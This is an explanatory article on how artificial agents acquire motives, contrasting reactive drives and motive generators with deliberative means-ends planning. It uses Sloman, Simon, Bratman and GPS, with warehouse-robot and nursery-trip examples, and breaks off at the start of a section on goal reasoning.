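# Reactive and deliberative sources of motivation in agent design

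## What is a motive, and in what two ways can an agent come to have one?

An agent, in artificial intelligence and cognitive science, is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them: a robot, a trading program, an animal, a person. Much of the research on agents concerns how they get what they want. Designers have given two answers to the separate question of how an agent comes to want something. A reactive motive is one that a mechanism in the agent produces directly when some condition holds, without any reasoning about what achieving it would bring, as an empty stomach makes an animal want food. A deliberative motive is one that the agent adopts as a result of reasoning, most often because it is a means to something the agent already wants, as when someone who wants to catch an early train comes to want an alarm clock.

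A motive is a specification of something to achieve, keep up or prevent that tends to influence what the agent does. People who build planning systems call this a "goal". The agent may postpone acting on a motive, or act on other motives instead. *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991), a design study from the University of Birmingham, also allows for goals that the agent never considers, because considering a goal takes resources that other work may need. It uses the broader term "motivator" to also cover motive generators, which produce new motives, and comparators, which rank one motive against another.

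### Beliefs, reflexes, plans and rewards

A battery-powered warehouse robot may believe that its battery is full, and it may also have the goal that its battery be full. The belief and the goal have the same content. If the battery turns out to be half empty, the robot should correct the belief, which is wrong, but it should respond to the unmet goal by recharging the battery.

A reflex is simpler than either. If the robot's bumper touches a shelf, a switch cuts the current to the wheels, much as a tap below the kneecap makes the leg kick. A fixed connection links the stimulus to the movement, and nothing in the robot specifies an outcome that the movement could achieve or fail to achieve.

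Plans also differ from motives, though the two are easier to confuse because a planner's output is full of goals. A plan is a course of action, which can exist without anyone wanting to follow it. Navigation software, for example, can work out a route to a town that nobody means to visit. A motive can also exist without a plan. Beaudoin and Sloman point out that when planning fails, the agent may improvise, postpone the goal or reject it, and that rejected goals often come back.

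A reward is a benefit that the agent gets or, in machine learning, a number that a learning procedure is designed to maximize. A motive specifies what the agent wants to happen, and a reward may follow if it does. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, begins from the psychologists' distinction between doing something for a prize, a grade or a well-paid job and doing it for its own sake. Two students can have the same motive, to finish a book, even if one is reading it for an outside reward, such as a grade, and the other out of interest.

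An agent with only beliefs, reflexes and an excellent planner would do very little beyond its reflexes. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher, finds this point in David Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions. In *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation* (2009), he reads Hume as saying that no amount of factual knowledge or reasoning skill makes an agent act until some control mechanism selects among the actions they make possible. The warehouse robot may know where the charger and forty pallets are and be able to compute a route to each, but it still needs a mechanism that selects a destination.

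In an earlier paper, *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, Sloman (2004) called Hume's point a truism that needs no empirical evidence. That seems right, but the truism leaves open what kind of mechanism supplies motives. Something has to select, and a fixed list of priorities would do that as well as a rich inner life would.

### Reactive and deliberative mechanisms

A reactive mechanism responds directly to a present condition, inside or outside the agent, without representing what would follow from alternative responses. The response may be a movement or a new motive. A deliberative mechanism constructs descriptions of actions the agent has not taken, compares them and selects one.

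Researchers disagree about where the border between reactive and deliberative lies. Sloman complained in 2004 that some apply "deliberative" to any component that can evaluate two possibilities and choose one. That would include a small neural network whose units for "turn left" and "turn right" suppress each other until only the stronger stays active. Sloman calls such a network "proto-deliberative". For him, deliberation requires a mechanism that can consider and compare courses of action several steps long, in a notation with compositional semantics, meaning that the meaning of a whole description depends on its parts and how they are combined. Such a notation lets an agent describe a sequence of actions it has never encountered. He does not claim that his border is the correct one, only that people misunderstand each other if they draw it in different places. The stricter usage is better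 for studying motives, because an agent that adopts one goal as a means to another has to represent at least how the two are connected, and a contest between two active units does not represent that connection.

It can be hard to tell from outside whether a system is reactive or deliberative. Sloman notes that evolution or training can make a reactive system behave much like a deliberative one, though the deliberative system produces the behaviour more creatively and needs far less storage for special cases.

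The two kinds of mechanism once belonged to rival schools. The planning programs of the 1960s and 1970s took a goal from a human operator and searched for actions that would reach it. The behaviour-based robots of the 1980s, of which Rodney Brooks's at MIT are the best known, ran on layers of reactive rules with no central plan. Designers have been building hybrids ever since. In *Why does an Agent Act* (1995), Morignot and Hayes-Roth aimed to combine the goal achievement of traditional AI with what they called the "survival instinct" of the new kind.

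### Where a motive comes from and how the agent pursues it

"Reactive" and "deliberative" can describe the process that produced a motive or the process by which the agent pursues it. Much confusion comes from failing to distinguish the two. The warehouse robot can reach its charger in four ways. Two of them start from a drive, which is an internal variable that produces or strengthens motives when it leaves an acceptable range. Here, that variable is the battery's charge.

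| What starts it | The robot plans its way there | A ready-made routine takes it there |
|---|---|---|
| **The charge falls below a set level** | A rule posts the goal "be charged", and a planner finds the route | The low reading starts a fixed docking routine |
| **A long delivery needs a full battery** | The planner posts "be charged" as a step towards the delivery, then plans the route | The planner posts "be charged", and the robot follows the signal of a beacon on the charger |

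How an agent comes to have a goal doesn't determine how it pursues that goal, or vice versa, though the agent's behavior looks much the same from outside in each case. Suppose low charge triggers a robot's goal of being charged, and a planner then works out how to achieve it. The planner will create subgoals along the way, such as "be in aisle 3". These are deliberative because each exists to serve a larger goal. The goal of being charged remains reactive, however much planning follows, because no reasoning produced it. Similarly, a hungry person's goal of eating is reactive even if they read menus and book a table to achieve it.

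Engineers have built agents on this pattern. Coddington's *Motivations for MADbot* describes a robot architecture that generates goals in response to changes in its drives while it makes and carries out plans, and illustrates it with a Mars rover. Beaudoin and Sloman designed a simulated nursery in which simple robot "nannies" signal problems to a more capable "nursemaid", which usually responds with instructions. *A survey of motivation frameworks for intelligent systems* divides the designer's work into three questions that fit these systems: how to encode the drives, how to generate goals from them given the current state, and how to select which goals to act on. The agent then pursues the selected goals.

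It is just as ordinary for the robot to do the opposite, adopting the goal through reasoning and then homing in on a beacon. Beaudoin and Sloman observe that plans always leave some decisions for the moment of action or rely on the agent's habits and perception.

The distinction between original and derivative goals resembles the one between reactive and deliberative origins but does not quite match it. *A General Theory of Intelligence* sorts goals by source into original ones, which come to the system from outside, and derivative ones. For Beaudoin and Sloman, a goal has derivative importance when the agent recognises it as a means to another important end, and non-derivative importance when it matters to the agent in itself. Importance can change after a motive has arisen. Suppose low charge triggers the goal "be charged" in a robot, which then works out that it cannot finish the afternoon's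 deliveries without charging. The goal now has derivative importance as well, but its origin is still reactive. A human's order can also lead to a motive reactively, if the robot adopts every order it receives, or deliberatively, if it first checks whether the order serves its other goals.

### Does the docking routine contain a motive?

The fixed docking routine is the least clear of the four cases, because it is not obvious that the robot wants anything. Sloman describes primitive mechanisms in which goals, drives and needs exist only implicitly, in the current states of interacting subsystems. He contrasts these with more sophisticated mechanisms, which keep explicit, lasting records that can interact with other information over longer periods.

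Whether anything in the robot specifies an outcome depends on how the engineer wrote its charging routine. If the routine plays back a recorded series of wheel movements, it is a long reflex. The robot would make the same movements if the charger were gone, and nothing in it would register the failure. If the routine instead corrects the robot's heading along the way, and backs off and tries again until current flows into the battery, then something in the robot does specify an outcome, if only as the test that ends a loop.

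The looping routine has a goal in Sloman's implicit sense, but not a motive that the rest of the robot can use. One can argue that this test is enough for a motive, since it separates success from failure and governs what the robot does next. But the robot cannot postpone docking until the present delivery is done, weigh it against the delivery, or hand the problem to a planner when a fallen crate blocks the lane. If a planner had called the same beacon-following code, the planner would hold the explicit goal and could withdraw it. A robot that only ever docks by fixed routine is poor evidence for what reactive motives can do, because it may not have any.

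### Two meanings of "architecture-based"

Sloman coined the phrase "architecture-based motivation" to contrast it with reward-based motivation. An agent's architecture is the arrangement of mechanisms that make it up. An architecture-based motive exists because one of these mechanisms generated it, whether or not it brings the agent any reward. An agent selects a reward-based motive because it expects some benefit from achieving it. This distinction differs from the one between reactive and deliberative motivation, although "architecture-based" is easily mistaken for "reactive". Sloman was arguing against the view that all motives are reward-based.

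His distinction between architecture-based and reward-based motives is separate from the one between reactive and deliberative origins. The rule that posts "be charged" at low charge is reactive, and its motive is architecture-based. A program that lists several candidate goals, estimates the payoff of each and adopts the best is deliberating, and its resulting motive is reward-based. The planner that posts "be charged" because the delivery requires it is also deliberating, but it need not forecast a reward; it only has to work out what the delivery depends on. An agent can therefore reason its way to a motive with or without seeking a reward. *If Intelligence Isn't Binary, What Is It?*, an essay by luccogzest, also separates these ideas, listing architecture-based motivation as one property of an intelligent architecture and reactive and deliberative processing as another.

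Sloman also used "architecture-based" in a different sense, to describe concepts. In *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind* (2002), he argued that our ordinary concepts of mind rest on unstated assumptions about architecture. In *The architectural basis of affective states and processes*, Sloman, Chrisley and Scheutz then refined such concepts by asking which states a given architecture can support. An architecture-based concept of fear defines what fear is in a particular design and implies nothing about reward.

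### Simon's starting point

The modern discussion starts with the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who objected in 1963 that human thinking serves many motives at once and that no computer program did. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, largely accepted this description, writing that most programs that modeled thought appeared to be "driven by a single top-level goal, or motive". A program for walking to the 1400 block, for example, calls a routine for walking one block, which calls a routine for taking a step. Everything the system does serves the top routine, so hunger, fear or a sudden movement at the edge of vision cannot influence what it does.

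Simon took the human nervous system to be a serial processor that can do only a few things at a time but serves an organism with many needs. He first proposed handling these needs with a queue. When a drive evokes a goal, such as finding food, the organism starts on it at once if idle; otherwise the goal waits until the current program ends. This works if the needs take up only a small fraction of the available time on average and each goal arises early enough. Hunger, for example, must set in while the body's reserves can still last through the expected search for a meal.

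The second condition is hard to meet in a world with deadlines. Suppose the warehouse robot's battery lasts eight hours, a delivery takes up to fifty minutes and reaching a free charger takes up to thirty. If the goal "be charged" must wait for the current delivery to finish, it has to arise within six hours and forty minutes. If the robot can interrupt the delivery, the goal can arise as late as seven and a half hours. Raising goals earlier would not help with a shelf that suddenly starts to topple.

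Simon therefore added an interrupt system. A process must check almost continuously for conditions that call for an interruption, and it must be able to set the running program aside, either permanently or until the emergency is over. For needs like hunger and thirst, he proposed a drive level that rises with the hours of deprivation and a threshold at which the goal becomes urgent and interrupts the program. Loud or unexpected events can also interrupt it, as can associations in memory, such as when a thought brings on anxiety.

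An interruption can trigger complex behaviour. In Simon's 1967 example, a trained soldier hears approaching aircraft and begins an elaborate chain of goal-directed activity. The sound directly creates a new goal, which the soldier then pursues through organised action, so the example already separates how a goal arises from how it is pursued. Simon identified the interrupt mechanism with emotion, but that matters less here. Sloman warns that "emotion" has come to cover so much that many claims about it are really claims about motives and preferences.

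The part of Simon's argument most open to doubt is his claim that the brain is serial, which he supported with the narrow span of attention and the difficulty of coordinating parallel processes that depend on one another. His conclusion requires only that the agent's resources be limited. Beaudoin and Sloman, who start from his paper, want a lot of processing to run in parallel, but their agent still can't assess and plan for a large set of motives at once or be in two places. They also drop the single top-level goal, since people have many independent motivators that don't derive from anything higher. New goals must therefore be able to arise while the agent is busy with old ones. Some of them must be able to interrupt its work, but if all of them did, it would never finish a task.

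## How does a reactive mechanism produce a motive?

An agent needs very little machinery to produce a motive without reasoning its way to it. In his 2009 note on architecture-based motivation, Sloman describes a minimal design with two stores of information and a few mechanisms that work on them. Perception fills a store of beliefs about recent events. A motive generator copies the content of one belief, perhaps with a change, into a store of desires. A selector then picks a desire and hands it to a planner, which works out how to bring it about. In outline:

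```
PERCEIVE:  for each event noticed,
               add a description of it to BELIEFS

GENERATE:  every so often,
               pick a recent belief b from BELIEFS
               d := the content of b, perhaps altered
               add d to DESIRES

PURSUE:    when the planner is free,
               pick a desire d from DESIRES
               give d to the planner as its goal
               carry out the plan
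```

Suppose a robot in a playroom sees a red ball roll off a table. PERCEIVE adds "the red ball rolled off the table at 10:04" to BELIEFS. GENERATE happens to pick that belief, drops the time, and adds "the red ball rolls off the table" to DESIRES. The wording has hardly changed, but the robot now uses it to describe something to bring about rather than to record something that happened.

PURSUE then passes the desire to the planner. The ball is on the floor by the sofa and must be on the table before it can roll off, so the planner posts the subgoals "hold the ball" and "ball on table" and adds a push at the end. A minute later the ball rolls off again, PERCEIVE records a new event, and the process can repeat. The subgoals are deliberative, but the desire that the ball roll off the table is reactive, because no step in GENERATE worked out what a rolling ball would be good for or estimated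 a reward. Whether every motive must ultimately serve a reward is a separate dispute.

Sloman calls processes of this kind "internal reflexes". Unlike a knee-jerk, an internal reflex produces a new motive, which the agent may or may not act on. The idea predates the 2009 note and appears in *Why robots will have emotions* (Sloman and Croucher, 1981), which refers to a "motive-generator" whose triggering can disturb the processes that other motives have started.

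*What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?* (Sloman, 1996) gives the general principle that every response in a reactive system, internal or external, happens as soon as its triggering condition holds, unless another reactive mechanism inhibits it. This is true whether the mechanism is built from neural networks, condition-action rules, procedure calls or a hard-wired circuit.

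The bare design would also copy things it shouldn't. A robot that saw another robot fall down the stairs could adopt falling down the stairs as a goal. The designer would have to restrict which beliefs GENERATE may pick and how it may alter them, and this would probably take most of the design effort.

### Why trigger a goal and not an action?

When the agent sees a ball fall, the reactive mechanism triggers a goal and leaves the details to later planning, when the agent can see where the ball is. An engineer could instead leave out DESIRES and the planner, and wire the sight of a falling ball directly to the arm movements that put it back on the table and push it. Sloman argues that this would work if the designer, or the evolutionary history of the species, had foreseen every situation in enough detail to supply the right movements for each. But neither can foresee whether the ball will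 stop by the sofa or under it, or whether the dog will have it.

The number of possible responses grows very fast as plans get longer. Sloman notes that if an agent makes K choices from N types of component, there are about N<sup>K</sup> combinations, so ten basic movements allow a million different six-movement plans. A purely reactive agent must already have the right sequence attached to each situation it meets, while a planner can search for one when the need arises. It can search in an internal model, which is quicker and less dangerous than trying sequences out in the world.

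A reactive system could still match a deliberative one in principle, but it would need more storage. Sloman (2001), in *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion*, adds that evolution would have needed far longer, and more varied circumstances, to arrive at all the necessary responses. He thinks the time and brain size required for a human-like agent are probably too large for the physical universe.

This somewhat overstates the case against direct action, because one reflex with feedback can cover many situations. The docking routine that corrects its heading as it goes doesn't need a separate entry for every position on the warehouse floor. But this kind of feedback can't easily produce a step that leads away from the target, such as fetching a stick to get the ball out from under the sofa.

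Planning also takes time. Beaudoin and Sloman note that events sometimes happen too fast for an agent to consider their implications or any alternatives. A robot under a toppling shelf should jump back immediately rather than form a goal to move and wait for a plan. For such cases Sloman includes a fast "alarm" mechanism that can redirect the whole system, though he concedes that it will typically be stupid and make mistakes. A designer therefore has reason to make the reactive mechanism trigger an action when time is short and much the same response nearly always works, and a goal when the right response depends on details.

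A designer who makes a condition trigger a goal still needs foresight, because they have to guess that the goal will usually be worth pursuing when the condition holds. If a child has put the ball on the floor on purpose, a robot with the goal of returning it to the table will be wrong however well it plans, and better planning will only make it more persistent. A goal fits more situations than a fixed series of movements because it leaves the choice of movements open, but it won't fit all of them.

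### Drives with a threshold

In the ball example, the content of the motive comes from whatever the robot happens to see. A drive works differently. The trigger is an internal variable, and the designer has written the goal in advance. Simon's hunger and thirst have this form. For the warehouse robot of the previous section, the rule might be:

```
if CHARGE < 25% and "be charged" is not in DESIRES:
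    add "be charged" to DESIRES

if CHARGE >= 90%:
    remove "be charged" from DESIRES
```

In general, a rule posts a goal when a variable leaves its acceptable range, which some variables, such as temperature, can do at either end. The check for an existing goal stops the rule from adding another copy on every cycle. The second, higher threshold is there because a robot that dropped the goal at 25% would leave the charger almost as soon as it arrived and return within minutes.

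So far the goal is either present or absent. To let it compete with other goals, the designer can make its strength grow with the deficit. If *L* is the lower limit and *x* the present value, a simple choice is

strength = (*L* − *x*) / *L*  when *x* < *L*, and 0 otherwise,

which rises from 0 at the limit to 1 when the battery is flat. Suppose that a full battery lasts eight hours and drains steadily, at 12.5 percentage points an hour, that *L* is 25%, and that the robot is making deliveries whose strength is a constant 0.4.

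| Time since full charge | Charge | Strength of "be charged" | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 h 00 min | 25% | 0 | Delivers; the rule is about to post the goal |
| 6 h 24 min | 20% | 0.2 | Delivers, with the goal waiting |
| 6 h 48 min | 15% | 0.4 | The two goals tie |
| 7 h 12 min | 10% | 0.6 | Charging is well ahead |

The robot turns towards the charger just after 6 hours 48 minutes, with 72 minutes of power left. Reaching a free charger takes at most 30 minutes, so it is safe. If the strength of the deliveries had been 0.8, the tie would have come at a charge of 5%, with 24 minutes left, and the robot might have run out of power in an aisle.

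Squaring the formula makes the strength grow slowly at first and then quickly, which moves the tie with the 0.4 deliveries to a charge of about 9%, or 44 minutes of power. The designer sets all these numbers in advance, by estimating how bad running flat would be compared with a late delivery, and the robot's own reasoning plays no part. A fixed threshold can therefore turn out badly when circumstances change. The steady drain is also a simplification. In the nursery that Beaudoin and Sloman designed, a robot's battery drains according to how far and how fast it travels, and drains faster when it carries another robot.

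A designer can also rank drives instead of giving them a strength that grows. Bryson's *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection* describes Edmund, an architecture she used to control a simulated animal that has to eat, drink, escape predators, keep clean, sleep in its den and mate. Each drive has a trigger and a priority. On every cycle, the program performs one small action for the highest-priority drive whose trigger holds, skipping any that are temporarily habituated. A low-priority drive doesn't overtake a high-priority one just by becoming more urgent, but the designer can get a similar effect by adding another drive with a more extreme trigger.

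A threshold drive implements a maintenance goal, a goal to keep a condition true over time, without storing that goal anywhere. The rule contains the acceptable range and adds a series of separate goals to DESIRES, each of which the robot achieves and then drops. This makes drives dependable for needs that the designer knows about. But the battery rule can only produce the goal "be charged", whereas GENERATE can produce goals that nobody listed, about objects that nobody knew would be in the room.

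### Variations, and generators that make generators

Sloman lists several motives a generator might produce in response to a perceived process, besides a motive to repeat it. One is to reverse the process, which for the rolling ball would be "the ball is back on the table". Another is to prevent the process, which the robot might do by standing a book along the edge. A third is to join in, as when the robot sees two children rolling a ball to each other and acquires the goal of taking a turn.

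A generator can also copy motives that the agent infers in others. The robot sees a child stretching an arm under the sofa, infers that the child wants the ball, and adopts a goal of its own. Which goal it adopts depends on how the generator handles the word "I". If the generator copies the child's goal, "I have the ball", unchanged, the robot competes for the ball, much as one toddler's interest in a toy sets off another's. If it replaces "I" with the child, the robot tries to help the child get the ball.

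A robot's motive to fetch a ball for a child can be reactive even if the robot needs a good deal of reasoning to infer that the child wants it. That reasoning produces a belief about the child, and the motive follows directly from the belief, without any reasoning about the consequences of fetching the ball. The motive would be deliberative if the robot fetched the ball because it had worked out that a contented child would stay out of its way.

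Some generators create new generators, which are rules that produce motives whenever their own triggers hold. Suppose a warehouse robot has the rule "when a supervisor calls something fragile, add a rule to move it whenever it is near an edge". If a supervisor calls a crate of glassware fragile, the robot adds, without deliberating, a rule that may produce motives for years. Sloman points out that internal reactions can form chains and can change internal states that trigger or modulate other reactions, which is one reason he regards reactive systems as potentially very powerful.

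Human ideals seem to work in a similar way. Sloman gives the example of wanting to be honest and generous, which he thinks is possible only for agents that can monitor and evaluate their own internal processes. That desire isn't aimed at any particular event. Much of its effect comes from the more specific motives it produces, such as wanting to go back to the shop after noticing one was given too much change. Whether these motives arise directly or through brief reasoning probably varies from person to person and from day to day.

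Sloman's 2009 note traces generators to design, evolution, learning and pathology. An engineer can write one, and evolution can preserve one because of effects that the animal never represents. Sloman remarks that much animal behaviour serves a community or a gene pool, and that genes may even depend on agents sometimes acting irrationally from their own point of view. An animal that copied the events around it might learn a lot about how its surroundings work, and this could keep a mechanism like GENERATE in the population without the animal ever wanting to learn.

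Learning can add generators by moving the products of deliberation into the reactive system. Sloman suggests that this happens when people learn to drive, read music or program fluently, and that it leaves the deliberative mechanism free for new problems. A learner driver may first adopt the goal of leaving a larger gap after thinking about stopping distances. After some years, the sight of brake lights close ahead produces the same goal without deliberation. The goal is now reactive, even though its generator came from earlier reasoning.

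A compulsion to check the front door is a plausible pathological example. The person may have locked the door a minute ago and firmly believe that it is locked, but the motive to check returns because this belief does not switch off the trigger as it should.

### Robots that store few goals or none

Some artificial agents behave sensibly even though it is hard to find any motive in them. Sloman describes the subsumption architecture, which Rodney Brooks developed for mobile robots in the 1980s, as a reactive layer alone. Several pipelines run in parallel from sensing to action, with factual information passing up the levels and control passing down. Brooks set rules against variable state, meaning information that a module keeps and changes as it runs, so the scarcity of stored goals was deliberate. According to Bryson, these rules strongly influenced later robots of this kind.

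In an early robot design by Brooks, the lowest layer keeps the robot away from obstacles, and the layer above makes it wander by issuing a new heading about every ten seconds. When a chair is near, the sensor readings make the robot turn away, and it keeps no record of the chair afterwards. Someone watching would say that the robot wants to avoid the chair, although nothing in the robot specifies that goal.

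The heading is harder to classify. It specifies something for the robot to do, lasts for several seconds, and continues to influence the robot's path while the lower layer steers around an obstacle. It is about as close to a motive as a single number can be. But the robot can't compare two headings or save one for later, because each new heading overwrites the last.

Pengi, a program that Philip Agre and David Chapman described in 1987, plays a video game in which bees chase a penguin through a maze of ice blocks, and the penguin can kill them by kicking blocks at them. Pengi makes no plans and keeps hardly any record from one moment to the next. It tracks objects by their role in the current situation, such as the bee chasing the penguin or a block between the two, and it kicks the block when all three line up. Its play looks purposeful because Agre and Chapman had the goal of killing bees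 and chose roles and connections that serve it, so the program did not need to store the goal. Termites may be a natural example. Sloman thinks they build their enormous mounds, with air conditioning and nursery chambers, by purely reactive means.

A system can have drives without producing motives. Bryson compares Edmund with an architecture that Toby Tyrrell designed for the same simulated animal. In Tyrrell's architecture, dirtiness, low health and distance from the den all feed activation into a network. The activation flows down through nodes for activities such as keeping clean and sleeping in the den, and the system makes no decision until the activation reaches individual actions. The needs therefore vary in strength, as in the battery example, but no rule posts "be clean" for another mechanism to pick up.

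An advantage of this arrangement is that it can select an action that serves two needs moderately well, which a system that first commits to one goal might never consider. It also suggests that an agent has a motive only if something in the agent specifies an outcome and that specification lasts long enough for other mechanisms to use it. A variable that only influences behaviour is not a motive.

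### What an explicit motive adds

Because the goal "be charged" is stored as a record, the warehouse robot can, for example, set it aside and return to it later, which a fixed docking routine doesn't allow. Between 6 hours and 6 hours 48 minutes, the goal stays in DESIRES while the robot keeps delivering. Tyrrell's network continually weighs needs against each other, but it has no stored goal to set aside and return to.

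A planner also needs a description of an outcome before it can start, and a high level of activation doesn't provide one. Because the planner uses only that description, it can plan for a goal that came from a drive, one copied from a rolling ball or one that a supervisor typed in.

Finally, the agent can drop an explicit motive when it learns a relevant fact, even if nothing it can currently sense has changed. Beaudoin and Sloman give the example of the goal of saving a baby that has just died. The agent should delete the goal and the actions that served it, so it has to know which actions those were. Beaudoin and Sloman suggest something like an index that links actions to motives.

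Brooks's robot does not need such an index. Its tendency to avoid the chair ends when the chair is gone. A stored goal, however, stays until something removes it. The battery rule removes "be charged" at 90%, but GENERATE, as written, has no line that removes a desire. A robot that ran it for an afternoon in a busy playroom would accumulate desires about balls that the children had already put away.

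## How does means-ends planning produce a motive?

Means-ends planning produces motives by working backwards from something the agent already wants. The planner identifies the conditions needed to achieve it, and the agent then wants to bring about each one that is missing. The classic program of this kind is the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in the late 1950s. It proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles, and they also meant it as a theory of how people solve problems.

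GPS compares a description of the present state with a description of the wanted state and picks out a difference between them. A table shows which operators, meaning actions the program can apply, tend to reduce which differences. GPS picks an operator from the table and checks its preconditions, which are the conditions that must hold before the operator will work. If they all hold, GPS applies the operator. If one doesn't, that precondition becomes a new goal, and GPS starts again on it. In outline:

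```
ACHIEVE(goal):
    repeat until the goal holds:
        D  := the most important difference between
              the present state and the goal
        OP := an operator that the table lists for reducing D
        for each precondition P of OP that does not hold:
            ACHIEVE(P)              # P is a new subgoal
        apply OP
```

If an operator does not lead to a solution, GPS goes back and tries another, a step the outline leaves out. GPS does all of this within its description of the problem, before anyone acts.

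Newell and Simon illustrated the method with a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference between the current state and the goal is distance, which driving reduces, but the car needs a new battery. The staff of a repair shop could install one if they knew about the problem, and the parent could tell them by telephone. Suppose the parent also doesn't have the shop's number.

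| Level | Goal | Difference | Operator | Precondition that does not hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | The child is at nursery | Distance | Drive there | The car runs |
| 1 | The car runs | A dead battery | Have the shop fit a new one | The shop knows about the battery |
| 2 | The shop knows about the battery | Missing information | Telephone the shop | The parent has the number |
| 3 | The parent has the number | Missing information | Look it up | None |

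The goals at levels 1, 2 and 3 are new deliberative motives. The parent woke up with no interest in the shop's telephone number and now wants it enough to search the kitchen for it. Each new goal serves the one above it in the table, so the number is for the call, the call is for the battery, and the battery is for the trip. The table gives no reason for the top goal. GPS got its top goals from its users. Whether planning must always start from a goal it did not supply is a separate question.

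### From possible plans to adopted ones

A parent who compares driving with taking the bus will also produce the subgoal of having change for the fare. If the parent decides to drive, that subgoal never influences what the parent does, so it was never a motive. Planning therefore produces motives only when the agent commits to one of the plans.

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) is mainly about commitment. It presents a design by a philosopher and two AI researchers that distinguishes plans the agent merely knows, as recipes, from plans the agent has adopted. An adopted plan is a structure of intentions. The design is an early belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture, meaning that it represents beliefs, desires and intentions fairly directly.

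After adopting a plan, an agent has to work out how to carry it out. Someone who has decided to read a certain book today has to get hold of it, perhaps from the library or a bookshop. She can concentrate on ways of getting the book and needn't consider everything else she might do with the day. If she settles on the bookshop, that intention is a new motive, and she then has to decide such things as which route to take and which credit card to use. Bratman and colleagues think that agents should usually leave such details open at first, because the world may change and planning them far in advance is often wasted effort. But she has to fill in each detail before the plan would fail without it. The Procedural Reasoning System, an agent program from the same period, acts on partial plans of this kind.

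An adopted plan also rules options out. If the same person plans to spend all her cash at lunch, paying cash for the book conflicts with that plan, so a filter removes the option before she weighs it. She can still consider paying by card. The filter is useful only if checking an option takes much less computation than weighing it, so Bratman and colleagues suggest simple checks, such as whether two actions overlap in time or place. With such simple checks, the filter may let through some incompatible options or block some compatible ones.

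A component called the opportunity analyzer proposes options that are not means to anything the agent already intends. It does this when the agent perceives a change, such as an unexpected chance or threat. It resembles the motive generators of the previous section, except that its output is only an option, which still has to pass the filter and be chosen over any rivals. If the agent adopts the option after that comparison, the resulting motive is deliberative, even though no larger goal required it.

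Plans can serve this purpose only if the agent mostly sticks to them, but an agent that never reconsidered a plan would act foolishly. The design therefore includes an override that lets certain incompatible options through the filter. Bratman and colleagues give the example of Rosie, an imaginary robot that sets out to repair a faulty screen by replacing its picture tube. If Rosie arrives and finds that someone has merely turned off the contrast, it should obviously reconsider. If the old tube turns out to be repairable, repairing it may be slightly better than replacing it, but the time spent deciding could outweigh the benefit. If the room contains a spare tube of a slightly different kind, Rosie may do best to ignore it.

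The authors argue that no override can get every such case right. To reconsider only when doing so will lead to a worthwhile change, the agent would have to know the outcome of its deliberation in advance, and it could then just as well switch plans without deliberating. A designer who makes Rosie reconsider less often saves time but misses more good alternatives. The argument seems sound, though it rests on examples like these and doesn't cover how often a robot should reconsider in practice.

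### How much does a subgoal matter?

The parent wants a battery because of the trip to nursery, so the battery has what Beaudoin and Sloman call derivative importance. A subgoal's importance is better measured as the value of the best plan that includes it minus the value of the best plan that does without it. The subgoal should not inherit the full importance of the larger goal whenever there is another way to reach that goal.

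Suppose getting the child to nursery is worth 10 to the parent. Making the phone call, replacing the battery and driving there reduces that value by 3 in total, and going by bus reduces it by 4. The best plan with the battery is then worth 7 and the best plan without it is worth 6, so the importance of the battery is only 1. If the bus drivers go on strike, the alternative is to stay at home, which is worth 0, so the importance of the battery rises to 7 even though the parent cares about nursery as much as before. The subgoal "the child is dressed" has an importance of 7 in both cases, because no plan works without it.

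A subgoal can also serve several larger goals. A parent who needs the car for work that afternoon has a reason to replace the battery even if the buses are running well.

Wilensky (1981), in *A Model for Planning in Everyday Situations*, describes a man, John, who is about to go outside for the newspaper when he notices it is raining. In one version, he gets his dog to fetch the paper, so he still wants the paper and gives up only going out himself. In another, he listens to the radio instead. He apparently wanted the paper for the news, which the radio gives him without the walk. The radio would not have helped if he had wanted the paper for the crossword.

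Wilensky's planner makes this kind of substitution by moving up the structure of goals. If it can't find another plan for a subgoal, it can reconsider the subgoal and look for a different way to achieve the goal above it. To do so, it must record which goal each subgoal serves. In the previous section, the desires that GENERATE copied from rolling balls had no such record.

### When should a subgoal lapse?

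The agent also uses that record to tell when to stop wanting something. In *Prioritized Goals and Subgoals in a Logical Account of Goal Change*, Khan and Lespérance say that an agent should drop a subgoal when it achieves the larger goal, drops that goal or finds that it has become impossible. Their example is an agent that wants to be rich. It adopts the subgoal of working hard and then, to work hard, the subgoal of being energetic. The entry for each subgoal includes the goals above it, so the last one reads "be rich and work hard and be energetic". By the end of the example, the agent has dropped both subgoals but still wants to be rich.

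Suppose the nursery sends a message that its heating has failed and it won't open today. A parent whose subgoals did not lapse would keep looking for the number, call the shop and pay for a battery, all for a cancelled trip. The mistake would be hard to notice because each step would succeed. In the architecture of Bratman and colleagues, the stale intention would also keep filtering out incompatible options, such as spending the morning at the park. If the parent needs the car for work, however, they should still plan to buy the battery, since only one of the reasons for it has gone.

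Agents can also give up too soon. Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues argue in *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems* that an agent should not drop a goal just because a plan for it has failed. They store each goal with a set of plans, a success condition and a failure condition, and the goal ends when either condition holds. In their example, a hungry cat plans to jump onto a chair and from there to a table with food on it. Someone moves the chair while the cat is on it, so the plan fails. The cat still wants the food and works out a new route along a shelf. It finds more food on the shelf, which meets the success condition, so it abandons the rest of the route. If someone had moved the food instead, the cat could have completed its first plan without getting anything to eat.

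A system can behave like this cat only if it stores what its goals are meant to bring about. Winikoff and colleagues complain that many agent platforms of their time stored only procedures, to avoid lengthy deliberation. An agent on such a platform has instructions for reaching the table but no statement that the purpose is to reach food, so it can't tell whether it has already succeeded or whether success has become impossible.

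An observer can sometimes tell whether a motive came from planning or reaction by checking whether it lapses when a larger goal does, since a purely reactive motive doesn't depend on a larger goal.

### Goals about planning

Reasoning can choose among an agent's ends or alter them, as well as find means to achieve them. In *Goal Reasoning*, Aha (2018) uses the title term for the study of agents that deliberate about and select their own objectives, but the idea is much older.

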